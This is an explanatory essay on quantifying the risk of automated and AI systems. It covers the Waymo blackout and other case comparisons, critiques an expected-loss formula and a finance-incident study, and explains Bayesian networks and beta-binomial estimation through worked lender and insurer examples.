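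Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, and that freeing them could be difficult if remote assistance treated each car separately.

The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services, the city's other way to reach a person. Dispatchers made 31 calls totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher, because staff were too busy to record everything, but says it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of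 the outage.

The accounts differ on when the trouble began. Waymo reported no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours, but firefighters who went to the substation at about 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car out of the way, and dispatchers started calling the hotline at around 3 p.m. There had also been a warning six months earlier, on June 8, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

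Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The evidence supports him, at least for the cars that were waiting for an answer, since they were behaving as designed. The design depended on an agent being available soon after a car asked for one. This may have been a good assumption on most days, when cars needed help at different times, but a power cut made hundreds of them likely to need it at once.

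Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there ask for help less often. More staff would also help, and giving emergency calls priority could too. But remote operators can also introduce errors. Companies say their cars would ignore dangerous advice from a remote operator, though Senator Markey's office says an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

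Robotaxis had similar trouble in 2026. After the July 4 fireworks, several stalled in traffic, and tow trucks took hours to get through the same congestion, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. The mayor asked the state for tougher rules for emergencies and major events. In November, several Waymo cars stalled in heavy rain, and the company suspended its Bay Area service before the next storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Suspending service leaves all riders without a car, but it takes one decision for the whole fleet and does not depend on how many agents are free.

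Crash records miss most of these failures, such as when a car holds up an ambulance without crashing. At a city hearing in March, a Waymo representative cited an 88% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse compared with human drivers, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Even if that estimate is accurate, it does not cover such delays.

### Response time, reversibility and shared causes

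| Case | Assumption about people | Time to respond | Can people undo the harm? | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care enrollment | Clinicians notice sick patients with low scores | Probably months | Partly, by enrolling patients later | Cost as the target for every patient |
| Sepsis alarm | Staff respond to alerts and watch other patients too | Hours | Often not | The same model in hundreds of hospitals |
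| 737 MAX | Pilots respond correctly at once | Seconds to minutes | No | One sensor triggered MCAS and other alarms |
| Cruise | An agent can act before the car moves | About two seconds | No | Potentially the same software in other cars |
| Waymo | An agent is free when a car needs one | Minutes | People can move the car but cannot recover the delay | A power cut affected many cars at once |

A detection rate is useful only if it specifies a time limit. An agent who recognizes every bad maneuver within ten seconds would have been too slow to help the woman under the Cruise car, but fast enough for a car waiting at an unlit traffic light. Making a machine wait gives people more time, and is a good choice if waiting is safe. A car stopped at a junction is usually safer than one dragging a pedestrian, but hundreds of stopped cars can keep ambulances from reaching people, and an aircraft in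 flight cannot stop.

A slow failure may be easier to reverse for each person but still do more harm in total. A health system can enroll a patient it overlooked last year, but it cannot restore the care the patient missed in the meantime. The cost-based score affected millions of people without raising an alarm.

Shared causes are the hardest to include in a model, because they can weaken a barrier just when people need it. Boeing tested pilots without the extra alarms, and Waymo's checks had worked in smaller outages. Both results were accurate for those conditions. Suppose remote agents answer 99% of requests promptly over a year. If most of the late answers come on the evening of a blackout, the rate that evening could be far below 99%, and a model that uses the yearly average would badly underestimate the harm.

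## How can expected loss be split into failure, spread and severity?

Boeing's assessment of MCAS depended on a number that nobody had measured, the chance that a crew would not correct the system in time. Srivastava and Sah give that kind of number its own place in a formula. They split the expected loss per decision, meaning the average over many similar decisions, into three factors:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

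P(F) is the probability of a failure, P(H | F, A) is the propagation probability at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average *severity*, the size of the loss when harm occurs. A lender might reduce P(F) with a better model, the propagation probability with more barriers, and severity with a cap on loan size.

### The lender's monthly loss

Srivastava and Sah's lender handles 1,000 applications a month with a 3% failure rate, and each harmful case costs it an average of $50,000 in fines, legal costs and damage to its reputation. At a propagation probability of 0.85, the expected loss per application is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275, or $1,275,000 a month. Human review lowers the probability to 0.15 and the expected loss to $225 per application, or $225,000 a month, which saves $1,050,000 a month. If review costs $100,000, the lender is $950,000 better off.

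The assumed detection rate of 85% looks high for this arrangement. People review only approvals above $10,000, so they never see smaller loans or applicants the system wrongly declined. They could catch 85% of all failures only if at least 85% were among the large approvals.

Review would be worthwhile even at a much lower detection rate. Reviewers who caught half the failures would still save $525,000 a month, and they would cover their cost by catching about 22%. Severity matters more than the detection rate. If a harmful case cost $5,000, reviewers who caught 85% would save only $105,000, barely more than they cost.

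### Deriving the formula

The derivation begins by separating decisions that cause harm from those that do not:

E[Loss] = E[Loss | H] × P(H) + E[Loss | no H] × P(no H)

Without harm there is no loss, so the second term is zero and the expected loss is E[S | H] × P(H). The probability of harm can then be split according to whether a failure occurred:

P(H) = P(H | F, A) × P(F | A) + P(H | no F, A) × P(no F | A)

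Srivastava and Sah assume that harm never occurs without a failure, which removes the second term here too. They also assume that the automation level does not affect the failure rate, so P(F | A) is simply P(F). Combining these results gives the formula.

The assumption about the failure rate is plausible where one team builds a model and another decides how to deploy it. But a company might test a highly automated system more thoroughly, which would lower its failure rate, or run so many cases through it that it encounters more unusual ones. Srivastava and Sah also suspect that high automation discouraged testing at Knight Capital.

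Severity may also rise with automation, because a faster system can do more damage before anyone stops it, but E[S | H] does not include A. Srivastava and Sah list this among their open questions.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a later paper apparently by the first of the two authors, makes all three factors depend on the particular system: P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H, F, A]. The formula covers only losses that result from failures. In this form, it follows from the definition of conditional probability and needs neither assumption. But a lender has to estimate all three factors again whenever it changes how people and software share the work.

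### Counting executed failures

A lender may never learn which of its wrong decisions hurt someone, so the propagation probability is hard to observe. Srivastava and Sah show that under certain conditions it equals the probability that the system executes a failed output, such as paying out a loan it should have declined. Harm must occur only through execution, and executing a failed output must always cause harm. The proof is short. If U is the execution of a failed output, then

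P(H | F, A) = P(H | U, F, A) × P(U | F, A)

and the first term on the right is 1 when harm is certain.

This is useful because a lender can log how many wrong approvals it pays out and test how quickly staff can stop a payment. But harm is rarely certain, even when a failure is executed. If a program reads $3,200 as $3,210, the loan probably goes out on the same terms and nobody is worse off. Suppose the lender executes 85% of its failures and 40% of those cause harm. The propagation probability is then 0.34, and the monthly loss is $510,000 instead of the $1,275,000 it would be if every executed failure caused harm. If failures cause harm only when executed, the propagation probability can't exceed the execution rate.

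Some harm comes from inaction. When a sepsis model misses a patient, it produces no alert, and she may die for lack of treatment. A hospital could count withholding treatment as an executed action, but it would first have to find those cases, which would not appear in an ordinary log of the system's actions.

### Why the automation score is a maximum

Averaging or multiplying the three automation scores would give a very different result from taking the highest. If a lender scores 0.5 for decision authority, 0.2 for difficulty of override and 0.9 for slowness of detection, the maximum is 0.9, the average is 0.53 and the product is 0.09. An average lets two good scores hide a bad one. A product hides even more, since one score of zero makes the whole product zero. (Srivastava and Sah describe the product as low only when all three scores are low, but that is true of the maximum.)

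Using the maximum is less convincing when one barrier can make up for another. If the lender's officers catch most bad loans before payment, slow detection afterwards matters less than a score of 0.9 implies. The score would stay at 0.9 even if the lender returned every decision to its officers.

Srivastava and Sah break the rule in their own example. A fully automated approval process scores 1 for decision authority, so its overall score must be 1, but they give it 0.9. Human approval scores 0.5, so the version with review cannot have the 0.1 they give it. These errors don't affect the monthly losses, which are calculated from assumed propagation probabilities rather than from A. Nobody has yet established how the propagation probability changes with A, and Srivastava and Sah leave the shape of that relationship open.

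### The cheapest level of automation

To find the best automation level, Srivastava and Sah add up the direct cost of running the system, the cost of oversight and the expected loss. The total can be lowest where a little more automation would save exactly as much in running and oversight costs as it adds in expected loss. In symbols, with C for cost and d/dA for the rate of change as automation rises:

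dC(running)/dA + dC(oversight)/dA + P(F) × E[S | H] × dP(H | F, A)/dA = 0

Suppose that at automation level A, running and oversight together cost $100 × (1 − A) per application, 3% of applications fail, each harmful case costs $5,000, and the propagation probability is A². The expected total per application is then 100 × (1 − A) + 150 × A². It is lowest, at about $83, when its rate of change, −100 + 300 × A, is zero, which happens when A is one third. No automation would cost $100 per application, and full automation would cost $150. If each harmful case cost $10,000, the best level of automation would fall to one sixth. More frequent failures or cheaper oversight would also lower the best level.

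The condition is sure to find the lowest cost only if each step up in automation adds at least as much to the propagation probability as the step before. If most of the increase came in a narrow middle range, the condition could select a level that costs far more than the lowest-cost one. A lender also has only a few arrangements to choose from, since decision authority has just three possible scores, so it would probably do better to estimate the total cost of each arrangement and compare them.

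Srivastava and Sah also ask how to divide a budget between preventing failures and stopping their spread. They recommend spending until the last dollar on each reduces expected loss by the same amount, which is sound. They also argue that reducing the propagation probability brings a higher return when that probability is high, but this does not follow from their formula alone. Each failure the lender prevents saves $42,500 when the propagation probability is 0.85 but only $7,500 when it is 0.15, so a high propagation probability makes *preventing failures* more valuable. Halving either probability halves the expected loss, so the better choice depends on which is cheaper to halve. Adding barriers may well be cheap for a lender that has almost none, but that is an assumption about costs.

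### The Knight Capital calculation

Srivastava and Sah apply the formula to Knight's loss, using an automation level of 0.9 and an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million:

$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

From this they conclude that P(F) was about 0.98 each time Knight installed software. This can't be right, because the formula gives an average loss over many installations, while $440 million is the loss from one. A single loss does not show that the loss was almost certain to happen. If 98% of installations had gone this wrong, Knight would hardly have survived until 2012.

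The other numbers are also unreliable. The calculation uses Knight's automation level, 0.9, as the propagation probability, although these are different quantities. It also uses a maximum loss, $500 million, instead of an average. With the $461.1 million loss that Knight later reported, P(F) comes out at 1.02, which is impossible for a probability.

Srivastava and Sah then estimate what Knight could have saved. They assume that a halt after five minutes and human approval of unusual orders would have given a propagation probability of 0.15, which puts the expected loss at $74 million, 83% below the actual loss. They also assume that better testing and staged releases would have lowered P(F) to 0.1, which puts it at $45 million, a reduction of 90%. Testing therefore gives the lower expected loss on their own figures, yet they conclude that Knight should have shifted money towards deployment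 controls. The percentages are not evidence for either policy, because they follow directly from the assumed probabilities and ignore cost.

Some of these measures are also hard to assign to a single factor. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute, so a halt after five minutes might have limited the loss to about $50 million, which would have reduced severity but not prevented harm. Installing new code on a small share of machines first, which Srivastava and Sah count as testing, also limits how far a fault can spread. A firm that assigns one measure to two factors could count its benefit twice.

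### One number for an uncertain probability

Srivastava and Sah call their framework Bayesian partly because of this formula, in which ∝ means "is proportional to" and π(H) is the prior probability of harm:

P(H | F, A) ∝ P(F | H) × P(A | H) × π(H)

They suggest that a company start with its industry's base rate and update it as incidents accumulate. The formula is valid if failure and automation level are independent among harmful cases, but it adds very little information. P(F | H) is 1 if harm requires a failure, and P(A | H) is 1 if the system always runs at the same automation level. The formula then reduces to the probability of harm divided by the probability of failure. For the automated lender, that is 0.0255 ÷ 0.03 = 0.85, the same value the example started with.

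The larger problem is that the formula gives a single value without showing how uncertain it is. Seventeen harmful cases in 20 failures and 1,700 in 2,000 both give 85%. After 20 failures the true rate could plausibly be 65% or 95%, whereas after 2,000 it is very probably within two points of 85%. A company deciding whether to remove its reviewers needs to know which situation it is in. A fuller Bayesian model would assign a probability to each possible value of the propagation probability and revise those probabilities as failures were logged.

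### Harm from systems that work as designed

The assumption that harm requires a failure excludes many real cases. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws on more than 200 reports in the public AI Incident Database and identifies six ways AI causes harm. At least two of them need no malfunction. In one, developers build a system to do harm, such as an app that makes fake intimate images of real people. In another, a system causes unintended harm because of where someone uses it.

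The health program that predicted patients' costs shows that expected loss depends on how failure is defined. If a failure is an inaccurate cost prediction, the program could have had very few, and the formula would give a small expected loss no matter how many sick patients missed out on help. A hospital can count the choice to predict costs as a failure only after somebody notices that the choice was wrong.

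Even rare harm from correct decisions can change the result. If 1% of the lender's 970 correct decisions hurt someone, that would add 9.7 harmful cases a month to the 4.5 that get past its reviewers, and better error-checking would not reduce the 9.7.

Srivastava handles this by estimating harm from intended behavior and from misuse separately, then adding both to the losses from failures, taking care not to count any loss twice. He also asks companies to calculate the loss in at least one severe but plausible scenario, because an average can hide a ruinous loss. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $500 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $50,000, but only the first could bankrupt a firm. He gives human review no credit until someone has measured it at a realistic workload using seeded errors (known mistakes placed among real cases). By that standard, the lender's 85% detection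 rate would not count. These corrections are sensible, though he acknowledges that nobody has tested whether his method leads to better decisions.

### The study of 203 finance incidents

A companion study, *Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI*, looks for the effect of automation in 203 finance incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 1998 to 2025 and classified by keyword. It finds that the conditional probability of harm was 5.76 times as high for highly automated systems as for systems under human supervision, with a 95% interval from 1.53 to 8.37. The p-value was 0.015, so if automation made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 1.5% of the time. The ratio is close to the one in the lender example (0.85 ÷ 0.15 = 5.67), but that example doesn't independently support the finding because its figures are assumptions.

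The interval is wide, and it accounts only for chance. A more serious problem is that estimating a propagation probability requires the total number of failures, including those that people caught, and the study does not have it. The database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event", according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), but a mistake that a loan officer quietly corrects is unlikely to be recorded there. The study therefore compares how often *recorded incidents* involved harm.

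Two invented cases show how far this can distort the ratio. Each starts with 1,000 failures in automated systems and 1,000 in supervised ones.

| Invented case | True propagation probability, automated / supervised | True ratio | Recorded harms | Recorded near misses | Ratio in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised firms record many more near misses | 20% / 20% | 1.0 | 100 / 100 | 25 / 400 | 4.0 |
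| Few near misses are public anywhere | 85% / 15% | 5.7 | 85 / 15 | 3 / 17 | 2.1 |

In one case, automation appears to quadruple the risk but actually makes no difference. In the other, its effect is nearly three times as large as it appears. The 5.76 could therefore be too high or too low.

Selective reporting adds to the problem. Hoffmann warns that the database relies on journalists and overrepresents incidents that attract attention. Financial incidents may be especially underreported. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, note that financial firms report trading incidents to regulators in confidence. They searched the public databases in December 2024 and found that several algorithmic trading incidents were missing, even though these had appeared in the news or on regulators' websites. *A pragmatic classification framework* argues that a database like this still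 gives a reasonable lower bound on most kinds of harm, which may be true of the number of harmful incidents but doesn't make the ratio of 5.76 a lower bound.

Keywords are also a weak way to measure automation. The database has no field for automation level, so it has to be inferred from the text. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) notes that incident records can rest on incomplete reports by third parties, and journalists may not know whether anyone reviewed a decision. They may also be more likely to call a system "automated" when it has done damage, which would inflate the ratio. Random coding errors would tend to shrink it instead.

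Other researchers have coded incidents more carefully, though for different questions. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) uses 1,331 hand-annotated incidents involving children and measures how well the annotators agreed on a sample of 150. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), two language models coded 1,901 incidents using rules written in advance. Both models came from the same company, so their agreement may partly reflect shared mistakes. Careful coding would measure automation better, but it would still miss failures that nobody reported.

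Srivastava and Sah set a higher standard for future work than the companion study meets: more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with low automation, coded by experts. They also recommend testing how strong a hidden difference between firms would have to be to explain a result. By their formula, a factor such as appetite for risk would have to be linked to both automation and harm by a ratio of about 11 to explain away the 5.76, but only about 2.4 to lower the bottom of the interval to no effect. The test does not account for missing incidents.

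Using supervisory data on US banks, the financial economists McLemore and Mihov found that banks investing more in AI had higher operational losses per dollar of assets, from both small, frequent incidents and rare, severe ones. The effect was stronger at banks with weaker risk management, as one would expect if good barriers stop failures from spreading. But investment in AI is not the same as automation, and the loss figures combine failure, spread and severity, any of which could have increased. To separate them, researchers would need banks' internal records of both the failures that staff caught and those they missed.

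## How does a Bayesian network trace a failure through several stages?

A lender that knows only its propagation probability cannot tell which stage let the failures through or which barrier to improve. A Bayesian network replaces that single number with separate probabilities for each stage and barrier, and records how these depend on one another. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized these networks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in fields from medical diagnosis to intelligence analysis have since refined the method.

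### An insurer's claims

Suppose an insurer processes 100,000 claims a year. One program extracts data from each claimant's documents, and another uses the data to calculate a score that determines whether the insurer pays. An automatic check then looks for wrong scores before any payment. An *escape* is a wrong output that gets past every barrier, which here means a wrong score that passes the check. All figures in this example are invented.

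The network has three *nodes*: extraction, score and check. An arrow runs from one node to another when the state of the first directly affects the probabilities of the second. One arrow runs from extraction to score, because bad data can make the score wrong. Another runs from score to check. A third runs from extraction to check, because the check relies on the same data and tends to accept a wrong score if it fits the data.

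Each node has a probability table, with a row for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. No node points to extraction, so its table needs only the probability that extraction is wrong, which is 2% per claim. When extraction is wrong, the score is wrong with probability 0.60, since some errors, such as a misspelled street name, don't affect it. When extraction is right, the score is wrong with probability 0.01. The check misses 50% of the wrong scores that follow an extraction error and 20% of other wrong scores. For simplicity, we assume it never flags a correct score.

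The *joint probability* is the probability that all the nodes are in particular states at once. The network gives it as a product, with one factor from each table:

P(extraction, score, check) = P(extraction) × P(score | extraction) × P(check | extraction, score)

The probability that a claim has an extraction error and a wrong score that the check misses is 0.02 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.006, or 600 claims in 100,000. The probability that a claim has no extraction error but still has a wrong score that the check misses is 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.00196, or 196 claims in 100,000. Altogether, the check misses 796 wrong scores.

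| | Claims | Wrong scores | Caught | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction wrong | 2,000 | 1,200 | 600 | 600 |
| Extraction right | 98,000 | 980 | 784 | 196 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,180 | 1,384 | 796 |

The arrow from extraction to check greatly changes the expected number of escapes. An insurer that had tested its check only on claims with correct data would assume a 20% miss rate for all 2,180 wrong scores and expect 436 escapes, little more than half the true number.

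Leaving out arrows keeps large networks manageable. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million possible combinations, but if each variable depends only on the one before it, 39 probabilities are enough to calculate the probability of every combination. But every missing arrow is an assumption, and a wrong one can distort the results, as in the earlier example of the 436.

### Working back from an escape

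We can also use the same tables to trace a failure back to an earlier stage. Of the 2,180 wrong scores, 1,200 (55%) follow an extraction error. Of the 796 escapes, 600 (75%) follow one. The share is higher among escapes because the check removes most of the other errors.

Only 43% of the errors that the check catches follow an extraction error, so an insurer that studied only these near misses would probably spend its money on the scoring program. But extraction errors cause three-quarters of the errors that the check misses.

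If the insurer made extraction perfect, 1,000 scores would still be wrong and 200 of them would escape. That is 596 fewer escapes, not 600, because a few claims with extraction errors would have had wrong scores anyway.

### Why adding a reviewer is an intervention

The insurer may also want to know what would happen if a person reviewed every claim, but its records of past reviews could be misleading. Suppose staff already review 5,000 claims with poor scans, and these include 1,000 of the 2,000 extraction errors. About 12.8% of the reviewed claims then have a wrong score, compared with 1.6% of the rest. The fact that a claim went to review is therefore evidence that its score is wrong, but the review did not cause the error, because a poor scan led to both.

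If the insurer orders a review of every claim, 2.18% of claims still go into review with wrong scores. To represent this in the network, a modeler deletes the arrow from scan quality to review, sets review to "yes" for every claim and leaves the other tables unchanged. Pearl's *do-calculus* gives general rules for predicting the effects of deliberate changes like this one. The calculation makes sense only if the arrows run from causes to effects. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) says that modelers often draw them that way when they plan to study interventions.

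Adding a reviewer to a process that had none means adding a node to the network, with its own probability table. The insurer has to estimate the reviewer's detection rate separately for errors that come from extraction, since a person who sees only the extracted data may miss the same errors that the check misses. The insurer should also ask whether the old tables are still accurate, because the check will miss more errors if the team that maintains it becomes less careful now that a person looks at everything.

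### Turning a fault tree into a network

Many engineers already have a fault tree or an event tree that can serve as a first draft of a Bayesian network. A *fault tree* starts with an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. An *event tree* starts with a first failure and works forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. Jackson and colleagues trace the large-scale use of both to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability of catastrophic accidents at US nuclear plants.

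In the insurer's fault tree, the unwanted event is an escape, which happens if the score is wrong *and* the check misses it. The score is wrong if an extraction error spoils it *or* the scoring program makes its own mistake. To convert the tree, a modeler makes each event a node and points the arrows towards the escape. The table for an "and" contains a probability of 1 in the row where all the inputs occur and 0 in every other row. The table for an "or" contains 0 in the row where none of the inputs occurs and 1 in every other row.

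At this point the network gives the same answer as the tree, but the modeler can replace the zeros and ones with other probabilities, or add an arrow from extraction to check. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, keep small trees inside a larger network because they consider trees easy to follow but worse than networks at handling shared causes and uncertain probabilities.

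### When the tables get too large

A node's table doubles in size with every yes-or-no cause that points to it, so ten causes require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, too many to fill from data. In 968 of those rows, at least three causes are present. If each cause is present in 2% of claims, independently of the others, each of those 968 rows would average less than one claim in 100,000. Experts would also struggle to fill the table, because few people have a view on how often a score is wrong when causes two, five and nine are present and the rest are not.

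The *noisy-OR* is a common shortcut. It assumes that each cause has its own chance of producing the error, whatever other causes are present. The error is then absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

P(error) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …, with one factor for each cause present

If three causes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of producing an error are all present, the probability of an error is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.75. Ten causes require ten numbers instead of 1,024. Modelers often add an eleventh, the *leak*, which is the probability of an error when none of the listed causes is present. In the claims example, the leak is the 1% chance of a wrong score without an extraction error.

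The noisy-OR cannot represent causes that do damage only in combination. The insurer's software might correctly read a foreign invoice, or an invoice with no currency symbol, but misread a foreign invoice with no currency symbol. Each cause is harmless alone, so the formula gives zero probability of error when both occur. Drury and colleagues describe a compromise in which interacting causes share their own small table. Ten causes in five pairs would need 20 numbers.

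### Adding time

The claims network describes an average claim and has no dates, so it cannot distinguish between different timings of the same 796 escapes. If the insurer handles 2,000 claims in each of 50 weeks and extraction errors occur at random, about 16 wrong scores escape each week. But if extraction works perfectly for 49 weeks and then, after a hospital redesigns its forms, fails on every claim for one week, the 796 escapes consist of four in each normal week and 600 in the bad one.

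A *dynamic* Bayesian network can distinguish these patterns. It repeats the nodes for each week and adds arrows from one week to the next. Suppose a working extraction program has a 1% chance of breaking each week, and a broken one has a 50% chance of being repaired by the next week. In the long run it is broken in about 2% of weeks, as before. But if staff discover that it was broken last week, the chance that it is broken now is 50%, so they have good reason to hold this week's payments.

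Including time also lets a network represent feedback loops, which an ordinary network cannot do because its arrows may never form a circle. For example, wrong scores can damage the data that the insurer uses to retrain its scoring program, which then produces more wrong scores. A dynamic network can represent this loop with an arrow from this month's scores to next month's program. Most current models of AI risk leave time out. Jackson and colleagues consider dynamic models feasible but warn that they require many more numbers and add uncertainty.

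### How AI risk researchers build these models

Experts supply many of the numbers in Bayesian networks. Drury and colleagues cite a review of 44 ecosystem models, only eight of which relied on data alone. AI risk researchers depend on experts even more, because they mostly study events that have rarely or never happened, such as AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure.

One response is to avoid precise numbers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and its access to the outside world, and trace how each could lead to harm. They also work back from possible harms to the features that would make them possible. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each of which can cover a factor of ten, and record the assumptions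 behind each choice. The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they are too coarse for many practical decisions, such as an insurer's choice between a check that lets through 796 errors and one that lets through 500.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues estimate specific numbers, mainly for cyberattacks. For a chosen scenario, they first estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack, assuming the attackers have no AI. Then they ask experts how each figure would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group and revise their answers, which the researchers then combine.

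Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those limits. For a probability, the researchers turn these answers into a *beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. An expert on the insurer's check might say that it misses about 50% of the wrong scores that follow extraction errors, and be 95% sure that the figure is between 30% and 70%. If the other figures are fixed, the number of escapes has a 95% range of 556 to 1,036.

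When many figures are uncertain, the researchers use *Monte Carlo sampling*. A computer repeatedly draws one value from each curve and calculates the result, which produces a range of results. Murray, Barrett and colleagues take all the values in a draw from the same expert. This is sensible because an expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about others, and mixing experts within a draw would cancel out some of that pessimism and make the range look too narrow.

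They also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice false probabilities. They gave him 12, three of them deliberately falsified, and he objected to all three. This is mildly encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three errors, and his silence about the other nine does not show that they were right.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine experts gave estimates for one of them, and language models acting as experts produced estimates at larger scale. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language models' probabilities were similar to the humans', but their estimates showed less total risk and less uncertainty. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the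 exact numbers for decisions yet, which seems right because most of the inputs are opinions.

### Accidents that no list of failures contains

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that safety is a property of a whole system, so assessing the parts separately cannot establish it. On this view, accidents can arise from interactions between parts that all work as intended. One example is the Waymo cars that waited for remote agents during the San Francisco blackout.

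Something similar could happen to the insurer. After a hailstorm, claims increase and the check flags so many that payments stall, so a manager loosens it to clear the backlog. The storm claims are also unusual, so the scoring program gets more of them wrong while the check catches fewer errors. No program has broken, and the manager's decision was reasonable given the information available. A network with nodes for extraction, score and check would still predict 796 escapes.

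Touzet and colleagues present Bayesian networks as part of the answer to Leveson, because a network can represent dependence between parts instead of just adding up their failure rates. This answers only half of the objection, because a network can represent any interaction its builders know about but not the ones nobody has thought of, which are the harder problem. AI may make this problem worse. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that an AI system can create new routes to failure that are not in any diagram, and they compare modeling such a system to modeling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

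One reply is to study the system as a whole before drawing the network. Leveson's method for this, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats a system as a set of control loops and looks for actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. An analyst using it would ask who can loosen the insurer's check, what they know when they do so, and what happens if they do it at a bad time. The answers would lead the analyst to add a "backlog" node to the network, with an arrow to the check. This is probably the best available reply because it can find interactions before they do damage, but it still depends on the analyst asking the right questions.

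Modelers can also use the leak to cover causes they have not listed. The insurer could estimate it by counting past errors that it cannot explain. An attack that has never happened provides no errors to count. Murray, Barrett and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity and accept that they have not included every route. Even a well-estimated leak can mislead, because it treats the unknown cause as independent of everything else. Suppose unlisted causes produce another 500 wrong scores. A check that misses 20% of them lets 100 through, but all 500 get through if whatever caused the errors also disabled the check, as a backlog might.

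Sensitivity tests show how much the answer depends on each number. If the insurer's extraction error rate is 3% instead of 2%, escapes rise from 796 to 1,094. If the check misses 60% of the wrong scores that follow extraction errors instead of 50%, escapes rise from 796 to 916. The insurer should therefore measure its extraction error rate especially carefully. But these tests don't check whether the arrows are right, and leaving out one arrow earlier in this example changed the answer by 360. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing several models with different structures. This can reveal which assumptions matter, although people with similar training may all leave out the same thing.

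Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who did not agree on which kind of model suits which risk. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which the paper finds is rarely justified. With ten inputs, any of 45 pairs could be related. Murray, Barrett and colleagues, for instance, do not link the number of attackers to an attack's chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers.

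Jackson and colleagues also say that many current estimates may be lower bounds on the risk, because models cover only some of the ways harm could happen. This is true only if the figures for the ways they do cover are about right, since an expert who overestimates those could still produce a total that is too high.

The objection therefore affects the network's estimates of total escapes more than its comparisons between fixes. If unknown interactions cause another 300 escapes a year, the insurer's figure of 796 is much too low, but perfect extraction would still prevent about 596 escapes, unless the unknown interactions involve extraction too. A network is thus a reasonable tool for deciding which known weakness to fix first, but a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

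The biggest gap that Jackson and colleagues identify is validation. Nobody can compare a model of catastrophic AI misuse with a record of catastrophes, and waiting for such a record would defeat the model's purpose. The insurer, by contrast, can test its network by rechecking a random sample of paid and declined claims by hand. If the sample suggests 1,200 escapes per 100,000 instead of 796, either one of the network's figures is wrong or the network is missing something. The total does not show which, but staff can trace the escapes in the sample back to their causes.

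## How can failure rates be estimated when failures are rare?

A hand check of 1,000 claims would turn up about eight of the insurer's escapes, enough for a rough estimate. Rarer failures may not appear in a sample of that size, but this does not mean that the failure rate is zero. Bayesian methods give a range of plausible rates. When failures are rare, the range depends heavily on what the assessor believed before the test.

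### No errors in 1,000 payslips

Suppose the lender tests a new payslip reader on 1,000 payslips and finds no errors. It can express its earlier belief about the error rate as a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a ÷ (a + b). If the reader makes k errors on n payslips, the lender updates this belief by simple addition:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

Statisticians call this *beta-binomial updating*. It assumes that every payslip has the same chance of an error and that errors are independent. Errors in payslips from one employer may not be independent, so 1,000 payslips from one employer are weaker evidence than 1,000 from many.

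With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the lender treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. The test changes this to Beta(1, 1001), which has a mean of about 0.10%, and the lender can be 95% sure that the rate is below about 0.30%. (With no errors in n trials, this upper bound is always close to 3 ÷ n.)

A lender that has used similar software might prefer a Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior, which has a mean of 1% and puts about half its probability on rates below 1 in 10,000. The same test then gives a posterior mean of about 0.01% and an upper bound of about 0.06%. Over the next 100,000 payslips, the lender would expect about 100 errors with the first prior and about 10 with the second.

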